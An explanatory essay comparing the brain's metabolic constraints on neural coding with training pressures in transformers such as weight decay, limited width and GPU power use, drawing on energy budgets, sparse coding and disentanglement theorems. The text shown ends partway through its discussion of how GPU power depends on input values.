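# Whether weight decay, finite capacity and compute limits act like metabolic constraints in large models

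## The question, the brain's energy costs and the parts of a transformer

A neural code is the pattern of activity by which a group of neurons represents something. Firing uses energy, which an animal has in limited supply, and neuroscientists have derived several features of the brain's codes from this constraint. For example, few neurons are active at any moment, and a neuron tracks one variable and ignores the rest. Large language models are also networks of many simple units, but it is not obvious that they face a comparable constraint that would produce similar features.

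A neuron that fires needlessly uses up some of the animal's glucose and oxygen. Nearly all current large language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. If a unit in a transformer outputs 50 where 0 would have worked just as well, the training loss, which is the number that training reduces, stays the same.

Other features of training might still limit activity indirectly. Engineers shrink all of a model's weights slightly at every step (weight decay), fix the network's width in advance, store its numbers with few bits, and pay for every hour of computation. Some of these constraints may limit activity while others may not.

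The answer matters to anyone who studies a model's internals. Suppose a researcher finds that the inputs that excite a unit most all concern tennis, and labels the unit "tennis". The label is only useful if the unit responds to tennis and little else. If something in training acts like an energy cost, there is a theoretical reason to expect sparse, single-purpose units. Otherwise, the units may still turn out that way for some other reason, but the researcher can't use evidence from neuroscience to support the label.

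Even in animals, energy is rarely the only explanation. Neurons in a rat's whisker system mostly respond less and less as the same touch repeats. Adibi and Lampl (2021), in *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System*, list energy conservation as one function of this decline, along with several that improve coding, such as reducing noise and detecting unusual stimuli.

### What the brain spends its energy on

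The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and takes roughly 20% of the oxygen a resting body consumes, according to Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*. The brain uses much of this oxygen to power ion pumps. During a spike (an action potential, the brief voltage pulse that travels along a neuron), sodium flows into the cell and potassium flows out. Pumps then restore the balance, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions they remove. When the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it may release a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate in the cortex. The transmitter opens channels in the receiving neuron and lets in more sodium, which that neuron must also pump out.

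Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added these costs up from anatomical and physiological data on rodents. They assigned 47% of signalling energy to action potentials, 34% to the postsynaptic effects of glutamate and 13% to the resting potential, the voltage that a neuron maintains between spikes. The figures assume that neurons fire four times a second on average (4 Hz). BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, reproduces the absolute numbers: each spike costs 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP molecules for the action potential itself and 3.28 × 10⁸ for the glutamate signalling that it sets off. Together with the resting cost, that makes a neuron's consumption a straight line in its firing rate r:

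ATP per neuron per second ≈ 4.4 × 10⁸ + 7.1 × 10⁸ × r

Attwell and Laughlin's figure for the action potential was too high. Sodium and potassium currents cancel where they overlap during a spike, so extra sodium has to enter to produce the same voltage. Because they had no measurements from mammalian cortex, Attwell and Laughlin used the value for the squid giant axon, in which about four times the minimum amount of sodium enters. Later recordings from mouse cortical neurons gave 1.24 times the minimum. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, compared models of seven neurons and found efficiencies (the minimum sodium entry divided by the actual entry) from 9% in the squid axon at 6.3°C to nearly 100% in a mouse thalamic cell. They also modelled two spikes of the same height and width, one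 of which let in 76% more sodium than the other, so the energy a spike uses can't be worked out from its shape alone.

In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the cortical energy budget using the lower energy use per spike and left the firing rate at 4 Hz.

| Cortical signalling energy at 4 Hz | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
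|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 21% |
| Postsynaptic currents | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 9% |
| Total, μmol ATP per gram per minute | 30 | 20.4 |

The saved energy could also support more activity. Sengupta and colleagues calculate that with the same total energy as in the original budget, the cortex could sustain an average firing rate of 6.8 Hz instead of 4 Hz. They describe this as a 60% increase, although going from 4 to 6.8 Hz is a 70% increase. Redoing the calculation with the per-spike figures above gives about 6.4 Hz, which does fit the 60%.

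Other evidence also suggests that synapses use a larger share of the energy, relative to spikes, than early estimates gave them. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* traces the early emphasis on spikes to a different assumption, which set the probability that a spike releases transmitter at a given synapse too low. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, adds that the budgets may underestimate the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold the transmitter. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the corrections all increase the synapses' share.

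Even with the more efficient action potential, a spike still uses about 4.5 × 10⁸ ATP molecules, down 37% from 7.1 × 10⁸. The synapses that the spike reaches account for almost three quarters of what it still uses.

### Costs per spike, costs per synapse and fixed upkeep

For a comparison with artificial networks it helps to sort these expenses by what makes them rise. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* gives a compact formula for the rate at which neural tissue uses glucose:

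glucose use = a₀ + a₁⟨r⟩ + bρₛf₀

The constant a₀ is the resting energy use. The middle term grows with the average firing rate ⟨r⟩ of the receiving neurons. The last term covers synaptic transmission and grows with the synapse density ρₛ and with f₀, the rate at which signals arrive at the synapses.

The energy per spike is what a neuron uses to produce the action potential each time it fires, whether or not any other cell uses the signal. The energy per synapse also depends on firing, but it scales with the number of connections that carry the signal, so a spike from a neuron with ten thousand working output synapses takes far more energy than a spike from one with ten. The receiving cells use most of this synaptic energy. Fixed upkeep consists of maintaining the resting potential and housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and lipids and moving material along the axon. A neuron needs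 energy for upkeep even if it never fires.

The size of the fixed part remains uncertain. Howarth and colleagues estimate that if housekeeping takes 25% of the cortex's energy, resting potentials take another 15%, leaving 60% that varies with activity. But estimates for housekeeping go as high as 50%, which would reduce the variable share to about 40%. The proportions also differ between tissues. In the cerebellar cortex, resting potentials alone take 54% of signalling energy, mainly because the granule cells are so small and numerous. The pressure against firing also depends on the neuron. Doubling the firing rate of the large Purkinje cells in the cerebellar cortex from 50 to 100 Hz, for example, raises the predicted total signalling energy there by only 8%.

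How to interpret the brain's energy limit also depends on the time scale. *The restless brain* notes that taking up a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% of the baseline. Faria-Pereira and Morais report that stimulation raises ATP production in the visual cortex by 12 to 17%. Most of the brain's energy goes to ongoing activity, so an energy limit is easier to interpret as a limit on average firing than on the response to any single stimulus.

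### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. For each token in the text it carries along a vector of, typically, several thousand numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

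x ← x + Block(RMSNorm(x))

Since blocks only add, whatever a block writes stays in the stream unless a later block writes something that cancels it.

RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalisation, rescales the vector to a standard length before the block reads it, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every number in the stream leaves the block's input practically unchanged. The input therefore depends on the stream's direction, and an entry's size matters only relative to the other entries.

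Attention blocks carry information from one token to another. Each consists of several heads. For the token at hand a head computes a query vector, and for that token and all earlier ones it computes a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

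The head uses these weights to average the values into its output. The weights always sum to one, so a head must attend to something, and lowering the weight on one token raises the total weight on the others.

Feed-forward blocks work on each token separately, in two steps:

h = φ(W_in x), output = W_out h

Researchers usually call the entries of h the "neurons", or units, of a language model, and hᵢ is the activation of unit i. The function φ allows a unit to be off. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Many current models use smoother or gated versions, which rarely produce exact zeros. Unit i affects the rest of the network only by adding hᵢ times column i of W_out to the residual stream.

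A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Features that are present at the same time then interfere with each other, so superposition works best for features that seldom occur together. A unit is polysemantic if it takes part in several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to a single concept.

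Training adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss. Over a text of T predictions this is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(actual next token at t)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on it, and at a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11. The usual rule for updating the weights is AdamW. For every weight w it takes the gradient g, the slope of L with respect to w, and keeps a running average m of g and a running average v of g². Then it makes the step

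w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

where η is the learning rate and the hats mark a correction for the first steps, when the averages still contain little data. The last term is weight decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for illustration, it takes 0.003% off every weight at each step. It contains the weight and two constants, and no activation appears in it, so any effect that it has on activity must be indirect.

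### Where a charge on activity would enter

In the brain's budget, energy rises in a straight line with the firing rate. The nearest counterpart in a transformer is a term that rises in a straight line with the size of the activations:

L_total = L + c · Σᵢ |hᵢ|

The sum runs over the units of all feed-forward blocks, averaged over tokens, and the constant c sets how strongly activity is penalized. This term is an L1 penalty. For a unit with a positive output, it adds c to the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Training then pushes the output down, unless a higher output reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the penalty. A closer copy of the biology would give every unit its own coefficient cᵢ, higher for units with many strong outgoing connections, since the revised estimate puts most of a spike's energy use at synapses.

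Standard pretraining minimises L without the second term. Suppose the unit that outputs 50 has a column of zeros in W_out, so nothing downstream depends on it. The slope of L with respect to its output is then zero, and no gradient reaches its incoming weights. With the penalty, the slope would be c, and training would push the output towards zero. If the column is not zero, the output changes the residual stream and may raise or lower the loss, but only through its effect on the predictions.

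The hardware adds no penalty for large activations either, because an ordinary dense matrix multiplication takes as many operations for an activation of 50 as for an activation of 0. Some training recipes add other terms to L, for instance to keep the final output scores from drifting or to spread tokens evenly over the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, but none of these terms penalizes a feed-forward unit for responding strongly.

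## How an energy budget is turned into a prediction about neurons

An energy budget shows how much energy neural activity uses. To predict a neural code from it, a theorist also has to specify what the neurons are for, and then look for the code that does this with the least energy. Neuroscientists have used such arguments to predict how many neurons fire at once, what pattern a neuron responds to, and whether a neuron mixes several variables. These predictions rest on different assumptions, so a large model could meet those for one prediction but not for another.

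### Information per unit of energy

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, worked out how often a neuron should fire if firing uses more energy than silence. In the simplest version of their argument, a neuron is either active or silent in each short time step. It is active with probability p, independently of what it did before, and there is no noise. The information it carries per step is then its entropy,

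H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which peaks at one bit when p = 0.5. A silent step costs one unit of energy and an active step costs r units, so the average cost is (1 − p) + rp. The most efficient neuron maximises the ratio

H(p) / ((1 − p) + rp)

At the maximum, the slope of this ratio is zero. Most terms in that equation cancel, leaving p = (1 − p)ʳ. If x = 1 − p is the probability of silence, the optimum is p = xʳ, where x solves x + xʳ = 1.

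| Cost of activity relative to silence (r) | Best p | Bits per step | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

With r = 10, a neuron should be active in about one step out of six. It carries less information per step than a neuron that is active half the time, but 43% more per unit of energy. For neurons with graded outputs too, the most efficient average firing rate generally falls as activity uses more energy, according to *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*. But if neurons use a lot of energy even when silent, it is more efficient to have fewer of them and use each one more. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) takes this point from earlier work by Niven and Laughlin.

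Real neurons do fire much less than half the time. *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures* (Levy and Baxter, 2002) compares observed rates of 10 to 20 Hz with the 200 Hz that would maximise information if energy use were ignored. If a neuron firing at 200 Hz is active in half of all steps, each step lasts 2.5 milliseconds and the observed rates correspond to p between 0.025 and 0.05. The formula gives these values when r is between about 60 and 150.

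The value of r is harder to determine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, calculated it from the rodent figures in the previous section and concluded that 30 to 40% of neurons should be active. Their ratio of 1.3 to 2.1 includes only the extra energy that active neurons use, so it corresponds to an r of 2.3 to 3.1 here. This r is low partly because they assign ten glial cells (the brain's support cells) to each neuron. The resting energy use in the previous section, 4.4 × 10⁸ ATP per second, covers a neuron and one glial cell. With that figure and a firing rate of 4 Hz, the optimal share of active neurons falls to about 20%.

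The length of the time step matters even more. Wang and colleagues use one second. A longer step increases the resting energy per step but not the energy per spike. With steps of 2.5 milliseconds, the budget of 7.1 × 10⁸ ATP per spike gives an r of about 640 and an optimal p of about 0.8%, or three spikes per second. This is close to the 4 Hz average used in the budget, but the match is weak evidence because a noiseless neuron with independent steps is a crude model. The argument is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular percentage of active neurons.

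In a dense matrix multiplication, zeros save no work, so r = 1. The denominator then equals 1 for any p, so energy drops out of the calculation and the argument gives no reason for a unit to be silent.

### Sparse codes and edge detectors

Levy and Baxter's formula predicts how often a neuron fires, but not what makes it fire. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field predicted what makes simple cells fire. Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Each one responds to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle.

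Their model describes a patch of an image I as a sum of features φᵢ, each multiplied by the activity aᵢ of one unit. It looks for the features and activities that minimise

E = ‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image. The second is a sparsity penalty, where the constant λ sets the penalty's strength and the function S, such as the absolute value |aᵢ|, grows with activity. When Olshausen and Field fitted the model to images of natural scenes, the features became small, oriented, edge-like patterns that resembled the patterns of light simple cells respond to (their receptive fields).

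Reconstruction alone would not have given this result, because many sets of features can rebuild the same images equally well. Suppose an image contains exactly one of two possible edges. A model with one unit for each edge describes the image with the activities (1, 0). A model whose two features are equal mixtures of the edges needs (0.71, 0.71). The absolute activities add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so the penalty favours a separate unit for each edge. A penalty on squared activity would be 1 in both cases, so it would favour neither. The lengths of the features also have to stay fixed, or the model could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activity and doubling the length of every feature.

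The prediction also depends on the images. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few items from a large set can describe any one image. The same penalty could favour quite different features in data without this structure.

They used sparsity mainly to make the units' activities as statistically independent as possible, rather than to save energy. But the penalty discourages activity regardless of why it was included. With S(a) = |a|, it is the L1 term that standard pretraining leaves out.

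The prediction also depends on the exact form of the penalty. The original features did not match recorded simple cells perfectly. A later version of the algorithm minimised the number of active units instead of their average activity, and it learned the full set of observed shapes, including small fields with no orientation. A brain's energy use plausibly depends on both quantities, so the energy budget alone doesn't determine which version is right.

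### One factor per neuron

A neuron can fire rarely and still respond to several unrelated things. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) found conditions under which the code that uses the least energy has no such neurons. Their argument concerns factors, the separate variables that describe a task, such as an animal's location and an object's position relative to the animal.

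In their simplest theorem the factors e₁, e₂ and so on are independent. Each has an average of zero, a variance of σ² and a range from −a to a. The firing rate of neuron j is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline:

zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ

Energy is the average of the summed squared firing rates. Firing rates can't be negative. The total variance of the neurons is fixed at some value C, so they can't save energy by all going silent.

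If two factors each range from −a to a, a neuron that mixes them as 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has a minimum of −1.4a, reached when e₁ = −a and e₂ = a. It therefore needs a baseline of 1.4a to keep its rate from going below zero, while a neuron that tracks e₁ alone with a weight of 1 needs a baseline of only a. Both neurons have the same variance, σ², because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Since average squared activity is variance plus squared baseline, the mixed neuron uses σ² + 1.96a² and the unmixed one σ² + a². For factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, these come to 2.29 and 1.33, so mixing increases the energy by 72%.

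Adding up over all neurons gives

energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code the theorem allows. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two different factors, so every minimum-energy code is unmixed. If firing rates could be negative, the baselines could all be zero, and mixed and unmixed codes would use the same energy.

The argument does not require the factors to be independent. The mixed neuron needs a baseline of 1.4a only because e₁ is sometimes at its minimum while e₂ is at its maximum. If the two factors were always equal, its rate would vary as 0.2e₁ and a baseline of 0.2a would be enough. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) replaces independence with a condition on these extremes. If every combination of extreme values can occur, the lowest-energy code separates the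 factors, even if they are correlated. The result also holds for measures of activity other than the sum of squares.

### What the corrected theorem covers

Fixing the total variance doesn't make the neurons represent every factor, because a single neuron that tracked only one factor could supply all the variance. In Whittington and colleagues' second theorem, the neurons therefore receive data x = De, where the matrix D mixes the factors e, and a linear readout must recover the data exactly from their activity z, so that x = Wz + bₓ. The theorem assumes that the columns of D have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and that there are at least as many neurons as factors.

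Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the version published at a 2023 conference. The corrected theorem adds two assumptions. The first is that the squared readout weights sum to a fixed value K. If the sum only had to be finite, the network could keep shrinking its activity and enlarging the weights to compensate, so the energy would have no minimum. The second is that firing rates are linear in the factors, as in the simpler theorem. Under these conditions, every minimum-energy code is unmixed and represents all the factors.

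The linearity assumption excludes a kind of code that uses less energy. Whittington and colleagues' counterexample has four neurons and two factors, e₁ and e₂, again spread evenly between −1 and 1. The factors are combined into u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One neuron fires in proportion to u when u is positive and is otherwise silent, and a second does the same for −u. The other two do the same for v and −v. Subtracting the activities within each pair recovers u and v exactly, and from them the data. Each neuron responds to both factors, yet the average energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same K.

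Whittington and colleagues prove that no nonnegative code can do better than 2/3 in this example. An unmixed code can also reach 2/3 by using one pair of neurons for e₁ and −e₁ and another for e₂ and −e₂, so the energy cost no longer favours either arrangement. ReLU units in artificial networks are likewise either positive or silent, so the theorem doesn't show that an activity cost would unmix a ReLU layer with spare units. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

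### Removing the constraints one at a time

Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on inputs that mixed six independent factors. Besides the prediction error, the loss included penalties on squared activity, squared weights and negative activity, though some networks used a ReLU instead of the last penalty. With all three constraints, each hidden unit came to depend mainly on one factor. When any one constraint was removed, the hidden units mixed the factors again. Autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, gave similar results.

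The weight penalty, like the fixed K in the theorem, stops the network from shrinking its activity and enlarging its weights to compensate. These ablations suggest that a network needs penalties on both activity and weights, although Whittington and colleagues describe either one as sufficient.

The result was also weaker when the inputs were nonlinear. When the experimenters cubed the inputs, so that a network had to undo a nonlinear transformation, units in the early layers of deep networks still mixed the factors, and only later layers separated them. Whittington and colleagues suggest that a layer can separate factors only once its activity is close to linear in them.

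A sparsity penalty alone did not unmix the factors, although it had separated edges for Olshausen and Field, because the data were different. Take two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each unit tracks one factor, their absolute activities average 0.5 each, for a total of 1. If the units track u and v instead, the total is 0.94. The penalty is lower for the mixed code here, whereas with edges that appear one at a time it was lower for separate units. Consistent with this, when Whittington and colleagues trained a network on six categories, only one of which could be present at a time, a sparsity penalty gave each category its own units.

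If rates in a linear code cannot be negative, a unit's average activity equals its baseline, which changes the calculation again. The mixed neuron from the earlier example and a partner that tracks 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ have baselines totalling 2.8a, compared with 2a for two unmixed neurons, so an L1 penalty now favours separation. Whether an activity penalty produces single-purpose units therefore depends on the penalty, the activation function and how the features occur in the data.

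The theory has some support from animals. Grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. These points shifted towards rewarded places in some experiments but not in others. Whittington and colleagues modelled a space containing objects. When the objects moved between environments, the model's units split into one group for location and another for position relative to an object. When the objects always stayed in the same places, location and object position no longer varied independently, and the grid patterns warped towards the objects. In the animal experiment that found warping, the rodents kept running the same routes between rewards, which would also have tied location to reward.

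### How far a few constraints go

Whittington and Dorrell, two of the researchers behind this work, argue more broadly in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (January 2026) that a few biological constraints, together with the task and the fact that the brain is a neural network, explain much of how its neurons respond. They expect ion channels, dendrites and the details of spiking to matter less, since these mostly help the brain run whatever algorithm it uses.

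Biological constraints settle choices that the task leaves open. Limits on energy use discourage arbitrarily large activity. Because firing rates can't be negative, some mixtures of neurons use more energy than others. Constraints that depend on a neuron's position, such as the energy and space that long axons take up, favour placing similar neurons together. If this is right, the response of a single neuron can reveal which algorithm a network is using.

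Whittington and Dorrell grant that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. They note that in vision, researchers don't yet know the algorithm and often don't know the task either, so it is hard to test whether a few constraints account for it.

Whittington and Dorrell also equate energy minimisation with regularisation, the machine-learning term for penalties and other measures that favour simpler solutions. But one of their own examples gives different answers for a cost on activity and a cost on weights, such as weight decay, a common form of regularisation. The difference matters because most large models would already have an energy cost if weight decay were interchangeable with one.

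The example is twisted XOR, a task Jarvis and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its four inputs lie at the corners of a square, with coordinates of 1 or −1. The network must output 1 if the two coordinates have the same sign and −1 if they differ, and no straight line separates the two cases. Each input also has a third coordinate, which is Δ when the answer is 1 and −Δ when it is −1. A ReLU network can solve the task with two hidden units that read only the third coordinate, or with four hidden units that each respond to one corner.

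Whittington and Dorrell calculated the smallest sum of squared weights for each solution:

two units: 4/Δ

four units: 8/√(2 + Δ²)

At Δ = 0.5 these are 8 for two units and 5.3 for four, so four units give the lower value. At Δ = 1 they are 4 and 4.6, so two units do. The switch comes at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Jarvis and colleagues had found the same switching point by comparing how fast a network learns each solution, so a network that changes its solution there is not necessarily responding to a penalty.

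If we replace the weight cost with an activity cost and, as in the corrected theorem, fix the sum of the squared output weights at K, the two-unit solution has a lower cost than the four-unit solution for every Δ, so there is no switch. In both solutions, one hidden unit is active for each input. With two units, each squared output weight can be K/2, so the squared activity needed to produce an output of 1 or −1 is 2/K. With four units, it is 4/K. A small Δ gives the two-unit solution a high weight cost because its incoming weights have to be large, but the activity cost doesn't include incoming weights.

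## What a training pressure must do to replace an energy cost

The energy arguments predict different things, but each one weighs a task against a cost that neurons incur by firing. A substitute in a language model doesn't have to involve energy. It does have to push on the weights in the way that the argument's energy cost pushes on the neural code, which comes down to six conditions:

1. The pressure depends on how active the units are for each input.
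2. It operates while the model's weights are being learned, through the gradient or through selection among trained models.
3. It rises with each extra unit of activity.
4. The model can't escape it by rescaling, that is, by shrinking activations and enlarging later weights to match.
5. It distinguishes individual neurons from mixtures of neurons.
6. It is strong enough to change the solution.

The next five sections cover weight decay, limited width, low precision, expert routing and compute limits. Each ends with a verdict on whether that pressure meets these conditions.

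### Where the conditions come from

Energy drops out of Levy and Baxter's formula when an active unit uses no more energy than a silent one, so a training pressure must depend on activity to replace it. A fixed penalty doesn't depend on activity. For example, a model has the same number of parameters whether it processes a text about tennis or one about tax law, so penalizing that number doesn't push any unit to stay silent for either. A limit on average activity meets the requirement because every response adds to the average.

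Over many generations, natural selection can favour brains that use less energy. Gradient descent sets a language model's weights, and engineers then choose which trained models to keep. Their choice carries far less information than the gradient, which supplies a number for every weight at every step. Keeping one model out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, about what the engineers want. Such selection can plausibly settle a model's width or number of layers, but it can hardly tune a million separate units.

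A training pressure can depend on activity without increasing as activity increases. For example, a loss penalty on differences between the activations of units in a layer would push units above the average to respond less, but it would also push silent units to start responding. In the brain, by contrast, every additional spike uses more energy.

The rescaling escape follows from a property of ReLU. For any positive number α,

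ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z)

If training multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weights by α, every prediction stays the same. A unit with an activation of 50 and an outgoing weight of 0.02 adds 1 to an entry of the residual stream. With an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2, it still adds 1, but an L1 penalty on the activation is a hundred times lower. As α approaches zero, the penalty approaches zero too, but the same units still respond to the same inputs. Gated units can be rescaled in the same way, because one of their two branches is linear.

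A model can satisfy a penalty on the residual stream's overall size even more easily. If the token embeddings and the output of every block shrink by half, RMSNorm restores the vector's length before the next block reads it, and no later weight has to grow. The penalty would therefore do little to change what the stream represents.

A network can evade a penalty on activation size by shrinking its activations and enlarging the later weights to compensate. To prevent this, something has to limit the later weights or make small activations less useful than large ones, as adding noise of a fixed size to the activations does. A penalty on the number of active units also works, because rescaling doesn't change that number. Brains have a limit on the weights too, since strong synaptic connections use energy, as spikes do, according to Whittington and Dorrell.

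Whittington and Dorrell describe rescaling and rotation as symmetries, meaning changes to the neurons that leave the computation the same. A rotation replaces each neuron's activity with a mixture of several neurons' activities but preserves the total squared activity, so a squared penalty alone can't favour single-purpose neurons. They note that other penalties break this symmetry, as does the rule that firing rates can't be negative.

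In a transformer, this matters most in the residual stream. After moving RMSNorm's gains into the weights that follow, engineers could rotate the stream and adjust the weights of every block that reads from it or writes to it without changing the predictions. A squared penalty on the stream would also stay the same. In a feed-forward layer, the function φ acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations generally changes what the layer computes. A squared penalty can then favour one arrangement of units over another.

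How strong the pressure must be depends on what the task requires. For example, if a single unit with activation h has a prediction loss of ½(1 − h)² and an added penalty of ch, the best activation is 1 − c, or zero if c is greater than 1. Setting c to 0.001 leaves the activation at 0.999, while setting it to 1 silences the unit.

A small penalty can matter much more when the task has several equally good solutions, as when different sets of features reconstruct an image equally well. AdamW can amplify the penalty further because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. A weight whose only gradient comes from a small, steady penalty still moves by about the full learning rate η per step. The coefficient alone therefore doesn't show whether a penalty is strong enough.

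### Prices and caps

The charge c is a price: the model can be as active as it likes if the extra activity improves the predictions enough. A cap instead sets a maximum and charges nothing below it. To compare the two, let A be total activity and B the most that the cap allows. The Lagrangian combines the loss and the cap in one expression:

L + μ(A − B), with μ ≥ 0

At the best solution the cap allows, reducing activity slightly would raise the loss L by μ per unit removed. The multiplier μ is the cap's shadow price, which is how much L would fall per unit if the cap were loosened slightly. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explains the name through a firm that makes goods from limited resources. The multiplier is the value to the firm of one more unit of a resource, and it is zero if the firm has some of that resource left over.

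Without a charge, the best activation for the single unit above is 1. A cap of 0.6 holds it at 0.6, with a loss of 0.08 and a shadow price of 0.4. Raising the cap to 0.61 reduces the loss by about 0.004, which is 0.4 × 0.01. A charge of 0.4 per unit of activation would also give an activation of 0.6. A cap of 2 would not change the activation, so its shadow price is zero.

A fixed penalty and a cap are not always interchangeable. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that they are equivalent in convex problems if the penalty coefficient is right, but the training of deep networks is rarely convex. Its counterexample minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with a cap on sin x. If the cap is 0.5, the best permitted x is π/6, and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.58. If a fixed penalty on sin x replaces the cap, no coefficient makes π/6 the best choice. Any coefficient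 below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the cap, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0.

A binding cap on activity would therefore still discourage activity, but it could produce a different code than a fixed penalty would. Which penalty coefficient corresponds to a given cap is also hard to tell. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an experiment that aimed to remove half of a network's weights, in which a search over fixed coefficients took seven training runs to get close enough to that target. They propose adjusting the coefficient during training instead, raising it when the network exceeds the cap and lowering it when the network is below the cap.

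A cap built into the architecture can shape training without a term in the loss. The model learns its weights under the cap, so the gradient already reflects what the cap rules out, and condition 2 can hold. But the cap creates pressure only on the quantity it limits. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents weight decay as an approximate way to keep the sum of squared weights below some maximum, which would limit weights, not activity.

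A cap on width gives each unit a shadow price, equal to the reduction in loss that one more unit would bring. A layer capped at 10,000 units satisfies the cap whether all of them respond to an input or only ten do. The cap therefore resembles the energy needed to maintain a silent neuron more than the energy used by a spike. Since high maintenance energy favours using each neuron more, a binding limit on width could encourage activity instead of reducing it.

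### Testing the conditions on two known cases

An explicit penalty on activations and weights in a ReLU network should meet the six conditions, but the data centre's electricity bill should not, even though it is literally an energy cost.

| Condition | Penalty on activations and weights, with ReLU | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Depends on activity for each input | Yes | Partly, through the bits that store the numbers |
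| 2. Operates during learning | Yes, through the gradient | No |
| 3. Rises with each unit of activity | Yes | No |
| 4. Resists rescaling | Yes, because of the weight penalty | No consistent charge on size to escape |
| 5. Distinguishes individual neurons | Yes, because of the ReLU | Possibly, but it also depends on their order |
| 6. Strong enough | With large enough coefficients | No effect on the weights |

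The table uses the squared penalty from Whittington and colleagues, whereas the brain's energy use rises linearly with activity. Ten units with an activation of 1 incur a tenth of the squared penalty of one unit with an activation of 10, but a linear penalty would treat the two equally. The squared penalty meets condition 3 but tends to favour many weak responses over a few strong ones, so it is a poor model for predictions about sparse firing.

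Whittington and colleagues also varied the strength of the weight penalty in a variational autoencoder, a network whose standard loss already discourages large activations. They trained it on images with six underlying factors. With a stronger weight penalty, individual units generally matched individual factors more closely. Adding a ReLU to a standard version of the network also improved the match. These results support the conditions on strength and on individual neurons. The data also matter, so meeting all six conditions doesn't guarantee single-purpose units.

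### Why the electricity bill fails

A GPU's power use depends on the numbers it multiplies. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied matrices of a fixed size on an Nvidia A100 and changed only their contents. Power varied by up to 38%, while the running time for each number format stayed the same to within microseconds. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found variations of up to 67% on an A100.

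The running time can also change. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, describes a test on one Nvidia B300. Replacing normally distributed random weights with zeros cut the time for an ordinary matrix multiplication by 21%. It cut the time for a grouped multiplication, the kind that mixture-of-experts models use, by 39%. The test was a single run that did not isolate the cause, and the report does not conclude that the chip skips zeros.

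The power limit may explain part of the effect. According to *Joule is FLOP* (2026), matrix operations in language models routinely push GPUs to their power limit, about 1,000 watts on an Nvidia B200. At that limit, running time is roughly total energy divided by permitted power, so values that take more energy to process also take longer.

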